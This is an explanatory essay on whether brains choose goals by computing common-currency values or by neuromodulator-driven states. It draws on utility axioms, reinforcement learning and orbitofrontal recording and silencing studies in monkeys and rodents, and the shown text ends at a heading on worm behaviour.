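# How Brains Set Goals: Neuromodulation, Explicit Utility and the Design of Artificial Agents

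## What a goal, a utility function and a neuromodulator are

A goal is an outcome toward which a system organises its behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system represents that outcome. Animals have many goals, such as food, water, warmth, safety and company, and researchers have two different explanations of how a nervous system comes to pursue one rather than another. Neuroeconomics, which joins economics to brain science, holds that the brain gives each option a value on a common scale and takes the option with the highest value. Work on neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons respond and learn, often across many brain areas at once) describes a process that looks less like calculation, in which the chemicals put the animal into a state that changes what it notices, wants and learns. People who build artificial agents face a related problem,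 because they have to put something into the machine that makes it pursue some outcomes rather than others.

### One mouse, two explanations

A mouse sits at the mouth of its burrow at dusk. It is thirsty and has not eaten since the night before, and an owl's shadow has just crossed the ground in front of it. Seeds lie to the left and a puddle to the right.

In the value model, the mouse's brain calculates a number for each option, measuring fear in the same units as thirst. Suppose the seeds are worth 6, the water 8 and staying in the burrow 2, and crossing open ground carries a penalty of 5 because of the owl. The totals are then 1 for the seeds, 3 for the water and 2 for the burrow, so the mouse runs for the puddle. If the penalty rises to 7, the totals become −1, 1 and 2, and the mouse stays where it is.

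In the neuromodulator model, the shadow triggers the release of chemicals that act on much of the brain at once. The mouse freezes, its hearing sharpens, and the smell of seeds, which would have drawn it out a minute earlier, has little effect. Its brain never compares the value of the seeds with the danger of an owl. The defensive state lasts for some minutes after the shadow has gone. When it fades, thirst signals dominate, and the mouse goes to the puddle instead of the seeds.

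Both mice may end up drinking, but the models differ on what happened inside them and, to some extent, on timing and side effects. A state should persist after its trigger has gone, and it should alter posture and hearing as well as choice. A defender of the value model can reply that a sensible estimate of danger also fades slowly, so behaviour alone rarely shows which model is right.

### Utility functions and the theorem behind them

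A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If the numbers only need to record an order of preference, any numbers in the right order will do. But an order alone is not always enough to choose between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example with two gambles at even odds, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers record only an order, the 5 could just as well be a 10, which would raise the second gamble's average to 5 and make it look better instead.

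In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to measure how far apart the numbers in a utility function should be. Suppose you would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. Someone offers you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the odds until you like the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok equally. If the chance of Cardiff is then three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up your scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. You can choose any zero and unit, much as you can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

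This procedure works only if the agent's preferences hang together, and von Neumann and Morgenstern stated four conditions, or axioms, that make them do so:

- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. An agent that breaks this rule can end up paying to go round in a circle, swapping A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small sum for A.
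- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it. People who swear they would never risk death for $10 do cross the road to pick up a $10 note.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome, with the same probability, into two gambles does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

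They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility, or EU = Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ). The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, and it gives no way to compare one agent's utility of 0.75 with another's.

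People violate independence fairly readily. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard example in the 1950s. In one version, people choose between two options before one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The second is a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. When tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. No utility function fits both choices, because the change affects only the tickets on which the two options pay the same amount.

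Animals may have a better reason to break the axioms than people choosing between lotteries. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that a bodily drive acts less like a quantity to maximise than like a minimum to meet, because hunger and temperature have lethal limits. Such a requirement can conflict with independence. In an invented example, a mouse must keep its average risk of being caught at or below 5 per cent. A rich patch yields 10 units of food at 10 per cent risk, and a poor patch yields 2 units at no risk. The rich patch exceeds the limit, so the mouse prefers the poor one. Independence then requires it to prefer the poor patch to an even mixture of the two. But the mixture yields 6 units on average at 5 per cent risk, which is within the limit, so the mouse prefers the mixture.

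A utility function can get close to this. If it subtracts 0.8 units of food for each percentage point of risk, the two patches are equally good, and the mixture is as good as either. But no such function can make the mixture strictly better than both patches, as it is for a mouse with a limit on average risk. How much this matters depends on whether real animals have hard limits on average risk or just a steeply rising dislike of it, and the argument from lethal variables does not settle which.

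### "As if" and actually

Nothing in the theorem concerns what goes on in the agent's head. It starts from preferences and constructs a number that summarises them. Picture a mouse that takes safety whenever safety is on offer, failing that water, and failing that food. Among sure outcomes its choices are complete and transitive, so an economist can write down safety 3, water 2, food 1 and report that the mouse behaves as if it maximised utility. There is no 3 anywhere in the mouse. (Offer it gambles and even the summary fails, because an animal that refuses every chance of danger, however small, breaks continuity.)

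The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes the two attitudes as formalism, which treats the utility function as a convenient way to represent preferences, and psychological realism, which holds that it corresponds to a real quantity, such as the strength of a desire. Neuroeconomists need a stronger claim than either. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) describes value as a single internal dimension on which the brain places the options, and an option's position on it causes the choice. To be a common currency, value must represent how much better one option is than another, not just their order. Sripada accepts that this is an empirical claim and could turn out to be false. A brain might instead rely on fixed responses to situations, on habits, or on ranks.

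An agent can satisfy either reading without satisfying the other. The mouse with its fixed order of priorities has a utility function, at least when outcomes are certain, but computes no value. Sripada illustrates the reverse case with an employer choosing between two job candidates, A with the better personality and B with the better work ethic. People pick each about equally often. When a third candidate who closely resembles A is added, B keeps roughly the same share of the choices, while A's share drops by about half. The ratio of A's share to B's therefore depends on who else applied, which a consistent utility function does not allow.

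But a brain that computes value might produce this pattern. Suppose attention switches between personality and work ethic, and the brain keeps a noisy running total, for each candidate, of the advantages in view. B alone gains when work ethic is in view, while A and the near-copy share the gains when personality is. These totals are values in the mechanistic sense and they decide the choice, yet the choices still fail the economist's test. Inconsistent choice is therefore strong evidence against "as if" utility but much weaker evidence against value in the brain.

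Models built on rules of thumb may not describe the mental process behind people's choices. In *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, Moscati (2024) examines several such models and argues that the mental steps they posit are too demanding for real people to carry out, consciously or otherwise. If that is right, a good fit to choices doesn't identify the mechanism for either utility models or rule-of-thumb models. Settling the dispute then requires evidence from the brain, where many neurons do seem to track what an option is worth.

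### Reward, value, policy and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science concerned with agents that learn to act from feedback, and neuroscientists have borrowed most of its vocabulary. Reward is the signal that tells the learner how good what has just happened is. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Value, in this field, means the total future reward the learner expects from a state or an action. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and what the learner expected before:

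error = reward now + value of the new state − value of the old state

(The full version also discounts later rewards, which the example here leaves out.)

On an evening without owls, the mouse expects 4 units of reward at the mouth of its burrow. It starts down the right-hand path and smells water, which from experience leads it to expect 9 units. It hasn't drunk anything yet, but the error is already 0 + 9 − 4 = +5. If the mouse corrects its estimates by a fifth of each error, its estimate for the burrow mouth rises from 4 to 5. Its policy also shifts. If it used to turn right half the time, it might now do so 55 per cent of the time. When it reaches the puddle and drinks, it gets a reward of 10 and expects nothing further, so the error is 10 + 0 − 9 = +1. If the puddle had been dry, the error would have been −9.

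Neuroeconomists also use "value" to mean the subjective worth of one good. If the thirsty mouse will give up six seeds for a drink but not seven, a drink is worth about six seeds to it. The two senses are connected when an agent's expected reward adds up different kinds of reward, such as nourishment and safety, because the total can then serve as a common scale for comparing unlike options.

Reward and utility are also closely related. Hamidi and Deacon build on a theorem that Michael Bowling and colleagues published in 2023. Under this theorem, a reward function can match an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms above and a fifth about timing. So anything that breaks the axioms, such as the mouse's limit on risk, also challenges the idea that reward can fully describe goals.

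### What a neuromodulator does to a neuron

Most signalling between neurons is fast and targets a specific cell. One neuron releases a transmitter, usually glutamate or GABA, into a synapse, the narrow gap between it and the next cell. The receptor on the receiving cell is itself a channel, which opens within about a millisecond and lets charged particles through. This makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, an effect that usually ends within tens of milliseconds.

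Neuromodulators, by contrast, come from small groups of neurons. In the rat, a few thousand cells in the locus coeruleus, in the brainstem, supply noradrenaline to most of the forebrain. Each cell has a long, heavily branched fibre and releases much of its noradrenaline from swellings along the fibre that don't face a particular target cell. The noradrenaline then drifts through the surrounding fluid to cells that have receptors for it. Most neuromodulator receptors set off chemical reactions inside the cell instead of acting as channels themselves. These reactions can make the neuron fire more readily to the same input (a change of excitability) or make its synapses strengthen more easily after use (a change of plasticity). The effects build up and last over seconds or minutes, and sometimes hours.

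A neuromodulator thus carries little detail. Its effect depends on the cell it reaches. Dopamine, for example, makes some neurons more excitable and others less, according to which receptors they have. The two kinds of transmission also overlap, since one type of serotonin receptor is an ordinary fast channel.

This wide wiring makes these chemicals well suited to setting up persistent states, conditions of the nervous system that far outlast their trigger and bias many behaviours together. *Whole-organism behavioral profiling reveals a role for dopamine* (Cermak, Yu et al., 2020) lists several such states and the chemicals involved: noradrenaline for arousal and attention, the small proteins AgRP and NPY for hunger, and CRH and Tac2 for anxiety. The study itself is of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. On a lawn of bacteria, the worm alternates between roaming, when it explores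 quickly, and dwelling, when it stays in one small area. Serotonin starts and maintains dwelling, and a small protein called PDF does the same for roaming. Each state lasts from minutes to hours, and the worm switches between them abruptly.

### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments between the two models tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

In most artificial agents, an engineer determines what counts as good by writing the reward function. For animals, Hamidi and Deacon trace reward to the body's regulation of itself around setpoints, the levels of variables such as blood sodium that it tends to restore, and they trace the setpoints to evolution. Both models need an explanation of this kind, the value model for why water was worth 8 to the mouse and the neuromodulator model for why a dehydrated body triggers the state it does.

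Whether an agent compares its options on a common scale may depend on whether it is choosing or learning. Someone who has mastered rock, paper, scissors has a policy of playing each throw one third of the time, but those probabilities are not estimates of what each throw is worth. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, two critics of neuroeconomics, conclude that an agent can learn what to do without calculating the value of its options. Sripada replies that such an agent still learned its policy from total reward, a single number used to compare one set of habits with another, so it relied on a common scale while learning. The reply is fair, but it makes the thesis much easier to satisfy, because any creature that learns from one reward signal then has a common currency, even if it compares nothing when it acts.

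A neuromodulator's signal can be targeted instead of broadcast everywhere, and its effect can depend on which cells release it. Cermak and colleagues report that in the worm, serotonin from a neuron type called NSM drives dwelling, while serotonin from another type, ADF, has no apparent effect on dwelling but influences other behaviours.

A broadcast signal can carry a single number on a common scale, such as the +5 that the mouse registered when it smelled water. In what computer scientists call an actor-critic arrangement, the actor holds the policy, the critic holds the estimates of value, and the same error corrects both. In a brain, a small group of neurons with fibres reaching both parts could deliver that error by releasing more of some chemical than usual. A release below the usual level would stand for a negative error. Many neuroscientists think dopamine does roughly this. Physically,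 such a signal is a neuromodulator in every respect, since it spreads diffusely, has no specific target and changes plasticity wherever it lands. Yet its strength is one quantity, and because the rewards behind it included food, water and safety, it puts all of them on one scale. A hunger chemical may spread just as widely and vary just as smoothly in amount, but its level reflects the need for food, not how much food is worth compared with water or a safe burrow.

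## Whether the brain puts options on one scale of value

The best evidence for the value model comes from monkeys choosing between juices. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, fire in proportion to how much a juice is worth to the monkey, which neuroeconomists call its value. Later experiments that stimulated or silenced this region had mixed results, and some critics now doubt that the brain relies on such values for most choices.

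### Monkeys choosing juice

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), at Harvard Medical School, recorded from single neurons while monkeys chose between two juices. The monkey fixed its eyes on the centre of a screen, and a group of coloured squares appeared on each side. The colour stood for the juice and the number of squares for the amount. The monkey looked at the group it wanted and got that juice. The experimenters changed the amounts and swapped the sides from trial to trial.

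The choices show how much the monkey likes one juice relative to the other. Suppose it takes juice A when the offer is one drop of each. When the experimenters raise the amount of B to two drops, the monkey still mostly takes A. At three drops it takes each about half the time, and at four it mostly takes B. One drop of A is therefore worth about three drops of B to this monkey. The experimenters can now express the value of every offer in drops of B and compare each neuron's firing with that value.

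They found three types of neuron. An offer value cell follows the value of one of the two juices on offer, whichever juice the monkey takes. A chosen value cell follows the value of whatever the monkey takes. A chosen juice cell fires at one rate when the monkey takes A and at another when it takes B, regardless of the amounts. Here is what each type would follow across some invented offers, with one drop of A worth three of B:

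| Offer | Offer value, A | Offer value, B | Chosen juice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A or 1B | 9 | 1 | A | 9 |
| 2A or 1B | 6 | 1 | A | 6 |
| 1A or 1B | 3 | 1 | A | 3 |
| 1A or 2B | 3 | 2 | A | 3 |
| 1A or 4B | 3 | 4 | B | 4 |
| 1A or 6B | 3 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 1A or 10B | 3 | 10 | B | 10 |

The numbers in the last column fall and then rise, so a plot of a chosen value cell's firing across these offers is U-shaped. The cell fires as fast for two drops of A as for six drops of B. These rewards differ in taste and volume, but the monkey likes them equally, so equal firing is what we should expect if the cell encodes value on a common scale. Swapping the juices between left and right did not change the neurons' firing, so they seem to encode the value of goods and not eye movements. Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers researchers find neurons that encode the value of different goods*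 (2006) describes these neurons as assigning values to different goods on a common scale.

If a value belongs to the good itself, it should also stay the same when the alternative changes. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) reported that a monkey neuron's response to a given juice did not depend on which other juice was on offer. Such fixed values would explain why an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

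### Stimulating and silencing the neurons

A neuron can follow value and still play no part in choosing. To test for a causal role, experimenters interfere with the neurons and measure how choices change. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, summarise a session's choices with a curve:

probability of choosing B = Φ(*a*₀ + *a*₁ log(*q*_B/*q*_A))

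The *q*s are the amounts of each juice, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. (The full formula has another term for a bias towards the first or second offer.) The monkey is indifferent when the bracket equals zero, which happens when *q*_B/*q*_A = exp(−*a*₀/*a*₁). This ratio is the relative value, and it is about 3 when *a*₀ = −3.3 and *a*₁ = 3, as in the table.

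The second number, *a*₁, measures how steep the curve is, and so how consistent the monkey's choices are. With these figures, the monkey chooses four drops of B over one of A about 80 per cent of the time. If both numbers were halved, the relative value would still be 3, but the monkey would choose the four drops only 67 per cent of the time. So interference can change the relative value of the juices, or leave it unchanged and make the monkey's choices less consistent.

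In 2020 Ballesta and colleagues showed monkeys the two juices one after the other and passed a current of 25, 50 or 125 microamperes through the orbitofrontal cortex during one of the offers. The current biased choices, and one of the biases depended on the range of values on offer, because offer value cells adapt to that range. Suppose a cell fires between 0 and 20 spikes a second. Each unit of value adds five spikes a second if the session's offers run up to a value of 4, but only two if they run up to 10. If the electrode adds ten spikes a second, that amounts to 2 units of value in the first case and 5 in the second, so stimulation should favour the juice with the wider range. Such a bias is good evidence that the firing of offer value cells affects choice.

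Choices also became more erratic at 125 microamperes, but only when the stimulation came during the second offer. A current that strong can reach nearby nerve fibres that serve other regions, so in the 2022 experiment Ballesta and colleagues reduced the current to between 5 and 15 microamperes. They stimulated during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42, with about 400 trials a session. Neither kind of session shifted the relative value appreciably, but only stimulation during the second offer made the curve shallower. The monkey has to value each juice as it appears but can compare them only after seeing both, so the experimenters concluded that they had disturbed the comparison. The monkeys made no more errors than usual, responded as quickly, and did not fall back on habits such as repeating the last choice.

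The argument supports a role for the region in deciding, but it doesn't establish what the neurons compare. A circuit might produce the same result by comparing taste with taste and amount with amount, without ever giving either offer an overall value.

Studies that silenced the region in rodents have given conflicting results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) had six rats choose between food pellets in six flavours. Symbols on two touchscreens showed which flavours were on offer and how many pellets of each. A virus had made neurons in the middle part of the rats' orbitofrontal cortex sensitive to light, so that a laser could switch them off while the rat looked and chose. Across 50 pairs of sessions, one with light reaching the brain and one with the fibre blocked, silencing did not change the rats' choices. In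 the sessions where light reached the brain, the rats were on average indifferent between about 1.65 pellets of one flavour and one pellet of another, whether the laser was on or off. The choice curves were also equally steep. The same silencing disrupted these rats' performance on a task known to depend on this part of the brain, which shows that it worked. The team had earlier silenced the outer part of the region, also without effect on choice.

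Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*. Their rats chose between blackcurrant- and lemon-flavoured water. The type of pattern on a screen indicated the flavour, and its size usually indicated the amount. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in 12 rats made them less likely to take the larger reward and slower on easy choices. A rat's preference between the flavours on silenced trials was also unrelated to its preference on normal trials.

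Gore and colleagues then showed the same rats one cue at a time, so that they had no choice to make. The rats responded faster to cues for bigger rewards, and silencing the region did not change this. So the rats still knew what each cue was worth, or at least how much water it signalled, and the impairment was specific to choosing. Silencing only the fibres from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions, also made the rats worse at choosing the larger reward. It did not change their preference for blackcurrant or lemon.

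*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) also found that silencing the region disrupted choice, with relative values shifting erratically. It identified the same three groups of neurons as in monkeys, except that the mouse neurons represent offers by location. Gore and colleagues found much the same in rats, where the neurons mostly tracked the reward on the left, the reward on the right and the side chosen. Values tied to location are less abstract than the value of a good such as blackcurrant, which the monkey recordings suggested.

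Practice alone does not explain why the rat studies disagree. The region may matter for new choices but not for practised ones, and Gardner and colleagues cite evidence that established choices can be made without its outer part. Their rats had trained for months and saw the same 11 offers repeatedly within a session, so they could have stored an answer to each. But Gore's rats were also practised. They had reached a set standard before surgery and again before the tests, and the rats tested twice had similar preferences four months apart. The two teams also silenced different parts of the region with different light-sensitive proteins, and Gardner and colleagues suggest that several overlapping circuits can support this kind of choice.

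*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025), a review of theories about the orbitofrontal cortex, describes monkeys that learn which object hides which food and then eat their fill of the favourite food. Healthy monkeys switch to the objects that hide the other food. Monkeys with permanent damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex learn the original pairings normally but tend to keep picking the objects that hide the favourite. This suggests a more specific version of the idea, that the region may matter most when something has changed what a good is worth since the animal last learned about it. The review also describes a rival theory, in which the region represents the current situation and its rules, with value as one component. Under either theory, the region can't be the only place where the brain stores what is good to choose.

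### Whole options and single attributes

In the juice experiments, a neuron that followed the value of an offer could have been following its amount, its taste or both together. Perkins and Rich (2025) separated the attributes that make up an offer's value in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. A separate coloured bar on the screen showed each attribute of each drink, so the experimenters could see which attribute the monkey was looking at.

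Perkins and Rich also used colour to show whether a taller bar meant a better or a worse drink. A monkey that first combines sweetness and probability into one value for each drink should struggle when the two bars of a single drink follow opposite rules, while one that compares sweetness with sweetness should struggle when the two sweetness bars do. In about 21,000 trials where one drink was better on both attributes, the monkeys were less accurate only when bars for the same attribute followed opposite rules. Their eyes also moved more often between bars for the same attribute than between the two bars of one drink.

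Recordings from 322 neurons supported the same conclusion. At any moment, about 10 per cent of neurons combined the sweetness and probability of the drink the monkey went on to choose. Almost none did so for the drink it rejected, which is a problem for the value model because comparing the drinks' overall values requires both. Between 20 and 30 per cent tracked a single attribute. About 200 milliseconds after the monkey looked at a bar, some neurons fired faster the better the attribute shown there was, and slower the better the same attribute was in the other drink. When the monkey looked at the other drink's matching bar, the pattern reversed. These neurons seem to compare the drinks on one attribute at a time, the one the monkey is looking at.

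The study tested two monkeys on one task, which isn't enough to settle the matter. The screen also showed sweetness and probability as separate bars, which encourages separate comparisons, and real fruit doesn't display its attributes this way. The monkeys did weigh sweetness against probability, and a model that added the two fitted their choices well. So the brain still has to decide whether extra sweetness makes up for a lower chance of getting the drink. That decision could still use a common scale, either later in the process or elsewhere in the brain, but the scale would then apply to the differences between the drinks in each attribute, and the drinks themselves might never have values of their own.

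### The case against values, starting with rules of thumb

Four years before these recordings, Hayden and Niv argued in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that the brain can compute such values when it has to, but does not do so by default. They define value strictly, as the amount of common currency an option is worth regardless of the alternatives. Sripada's 2026 defence of the common currency is largely an answer to them.

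Hayden and Niv's first premise is that people and animals can choose well with rules of thumb. For example, someone comparing two flats might decide that rents of 900 and 920 a month are too close to matter, and move on to size. She then picks the flat with 70 square metres over the one with 50, without ever giving either an overall value. This rule is called the priority heuristic, and they note that it reproduces many of the oddities in human choice, including the ones Allais found. In laboratory studies, people also tend to look up information one attribute at a time across all the options.

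Rules of thumb can also produce signals that look like value, which makes brain recordings harder to interpret. Hayden and Niv give the example of a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site. The sites differ in about 20 features that matter, such as size, sunlight and wind. A scout checks three or four of these features, badly, and signals to the other bees how good the site seems. Scouts recruit followers to rival sites, and a site that gains followers attracts more. The scouts' signals would correlate with the quality of the site, even though no bee had calculated it.

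Sripada gives a good argument that a brain would benefit from a single scale. Without a common scale, an animal choosing among ten kinds of goods would need a separate exchange rate for each of the 45 pairs. With a common scale, it needs only ten numbers, one for the value of each kind. If a food turns out to make it ill, it changes one number instead of nine exchange rates. This efficiency is some reason to expect a common scale, but many arrangements in the brain are inefficient.

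Sripada concedes the main point about rules of thumb, that someone using one does not choose directly by comparing the values of the options. But he argues that something must select the rule, and that this selection depends on value. In a model by Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths, people learn how well each strategy works for each type of problem, counting accuracy in its favor and time against it, and pick the strategy with the best balance. The model did better than simpler alternatives in four learning scenarios. Sripada calls this a meta-level currency, used to compare ways of deciding instead of the options themselves.

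The brain may well assign values to strategies, but that doesn't show that it puts the options themselves on one scale. The neurons Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded were thought to encode the values of juices, which were the options. If the brain chooses a strategy by its value, and that strategy is to compare rents, it can choose a flat without any neuron encoding the flat's value.

### Firing that depends on the alternatives

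The second premise is that the supposed value neurons often respond to comparisons. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fired weakly for a reward B when the alternative was a better reward A, and strongly for the same B when the alternative was a worse reward C. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported stable responses, but Hayden and Niv argue that most studies agree with Tremblay and Schultz. When monkeys see one option after another, responses to the second often follow the difference between the two. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) reports many such neurons. Hayden and Niv argue that if the neurons encode the result of a comparison, they can't also be its input, so the input still needs explaining.

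Defenders can answer that the cells are adapting to the range of values. For example, a cell fires 20 spikes a second for a value of 4 when that is the best on offer, but only 8 when offers run up to 10. The cell's scale changes even though the good's value stays the same. On its own, this adaptation would cause arbitrary biases, because the same number of spikes would represent different values for different juices. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of values did not shift monkeys' preferences, so some later stage of the circuit must correct for the adaptation.

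Part of this disagreement is over the definition of a common currency. Sripada allows a currency to represent either the values of options or the sizes of the differences between them. A neuron that tracks the difference between two offers is therefore evidence for a common currency on his definition and evidence against one on Hayden and Niv's. His definition also allows choices to shift with the alternatives, as the example of the job candidates showed. So this premise doesn't refute his version, which keeps the idea that amounts on one scale decide the choice but drops the idea that each good has a stable value that exists before the choice.

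### The missing test of addition

If neurons hold values on a true scale, those values should be additive. Hayden and Niv complain that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this. They discuss a 2016 experiment by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, in which monkeys learned pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice. A computer program could use activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to identify the amount on offer better than chance. But it could do this even if the neurons merely had a different pattern for each outcome, without placing the outcomes on a scale of value.

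They propose showing the monkey a new combination of two pictures, each worth 0.1 millilitres of juice. If the neurons represent value, they should respond as they do to a single picture worth 0.2 millilitres. If they instead encode the identity of familiar outcomes, there is no reason to expect that response. However, neurons that measured volume would also pass this test. A positive result with two different juices would be harder to explain by volume alone.

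Experiments with mixtures of rewards come close to the test Hayden and Niv asked for. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* describes monkeys choosing between bundles that each contained two rewards in different amounts. The experimenters used the choices to draw indifference curves, which connect bundles that a monkey likes equally. Activity in orbitofrontal neurons followed these curves and was higher for bundles on higher curves. When the monkey had had enough of one reward, the curves changed shape and the neurons' responses changed with them. That change is hard to explain if the neurons encode the identity of outcomes rather than their value. The experiment still falls short of the test because it shows that neural activity follows the monkey's ranking of bundles, and a ranking doesn't require addition.

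More recording may never settle whether neurons represent value, because experimenters can measure value only through choices. Anything that affects choice, such as attention, will therefore correlate with value. If a neuron follows the animal's preferences perfectly, nobody can say whether it represents values or preferences. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* proposes that neurons can provide a second measurement. Experimenters first identify neurons that reliably follow value in ordinary choices, then use their firing to estimate value when choices look biased. Where the two measurements disagree, experimenters learn something about the bias. The method is sensible, but it still relies on choices to calibrate the neurons.

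Sripada offers no test of addition either. He relies on human brain scans in which activity in the ventral striatum and the ventral medial prefrontal cortex rises with the value of goods as different as food, money and attractive faces. This activity also predicts how people trade one good for another. These results support a common scale better than the juice results do, because the goods are less alike. But they are correlational, and Hayden and Niv's objection about attention applies to them too.

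### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

The last premise is that an animal can learn which action to take without learning what each action is worth. Hayden and Niv imagine an actor-critic learner choosing among four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Its critic estimates only the expected reward from the situation as a whole.

Suppose the animal first tries all four actions equally often, so that the critic's estimate settles at the average, 2.25 drops. The first action then produces an error of 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, the second −0.25, and the third and fourth +0.75 each. A positive error makes an action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so the animal shifts towards the third and fourth. Its average reward rises, and the critic's estimate follows. When the estimate reaches 2.8, the error for the second action has gone from −0.25 to −0.8, and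 the errors for the third and fourth have fallen from +0.75 to +0.2.

Luck decides whether the animal settles on the third action or the fourth. If it happens to take the third more often early on, that action gets more of the positive corrections, and the animal takes it even more often. The actor's weights, which are its tendencies to take each action, might pass through 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2 on the way to 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal now earns three drops every time, the most it can get. But the weights don't show that the fourth action pays as much as the third, or that the second pays twice as much as the first. The critic doesn't show this either, because it has only one number, 3, for the whole situation.

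Hayden and Niv think people often learn this way. In one experiment they cite, by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. With invented odds, one option in the first pair might win 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, while one option in the second pair might lose 25 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. The experimenters then offered a choice between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair. People tended to choose the one that loses. This makes sense if they had learned to avoid the first and pick the second, but not if they had learned what the options were worth. However, a learner that scored each outcome relative to its pair's average would make the same mistake, so the result doesn't rule out relative values.

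Sripada replies that a learned policy does carry information about value, since it favours the action that yields the most. But weights of 0, 0, 1, 0 show only which action to take, and his own definition requires a currency to show how much better one option is than another. His stronger reply is that the animal still used a common scale while it was learning, since errors such as −1.25 and +0.75 are amounts on that scale.

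This moves away from the original claim, which was about an animal comparing two juices at the moment of choice. It is also hard to reconcile with Padoa-Schioppa's own position. Barack quotes him as saying, in reply to an objection from the lesion studies, that values in economic choice and in learning theory "have nothing to do with one another". If he is right, a common currency in learning is no evidence for value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex.

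A brain with both kinds of system would also need a way to settle disagreements between them. Suppose a planning system assigns option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a system with a learned policy recommends B. The recommendation has no number to compare with the 12. Sripada's answer is again the meta-level, where the brain compares how accurate, fast and effortless each system has been and follows the better one. As with rules of thumb, this comparison assigns value to the systems, so the options don't need values. He cites experiments by Wouter Kool and colleagues in which higher stakes made people rely more on planning, but only where planning improved their results. A fixed rule to plan harder when the stakes rise would not produce that pattern. People therefore seem to weigh effort against benefits when choosing how to decide, though Sripada grants that the evidence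 is "certainly not decisive".

Networks that learn a policy can still come to represent value. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained 20 artificial neural networks on choices much like the monkeys', using an algorithm that adjusts a policy and also trains a critic. All 20 developed some units that tracked the value of individual offers, some that tracked the value of the chosen offer, and some that tracked the choice, although they weren't explicitly trained to value each option. When the researchers removed the connections among the units, the networks could no longer choose, but they still carried information about value. In a task that offered bundles of two goods, the networks chose as if they added the values of the two goods.

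The networks may have needed values because their offers kept changing. Hayden and Niv's four actions always give the same rewards, so a learner can remember which one is best and forget the amounts. In the juice tasks the amounts change from trial to trial, so knowing the best choice for one offer is little help with the next. Removing the third action would show whether an animal had learned the values or only which action to choose. An animal that knew what the actions were worth would switch straight to the fourth, the next best, but one that had learned only the weights 0, 0, 1 and 0 would have no reason to prefer the fourth to the first and would have to learn again.

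## How neuromodulators hold an animal to one pursuit and switch it to another

The juice experiments measure which drink an animal chooses when it already wants one. They don't explain why it pursues a drink in the first place, or why it keeps drinking when food is just as close. Neuromodulators seem to matter most at this earlier step. It is best understood in the worm *C. elegans*, where biologists can identify the individual cells involved. Experiments on mice that were both hungry and thirsty allow the most direct comparison with the value model.

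### Roaming and dwelling in a worm

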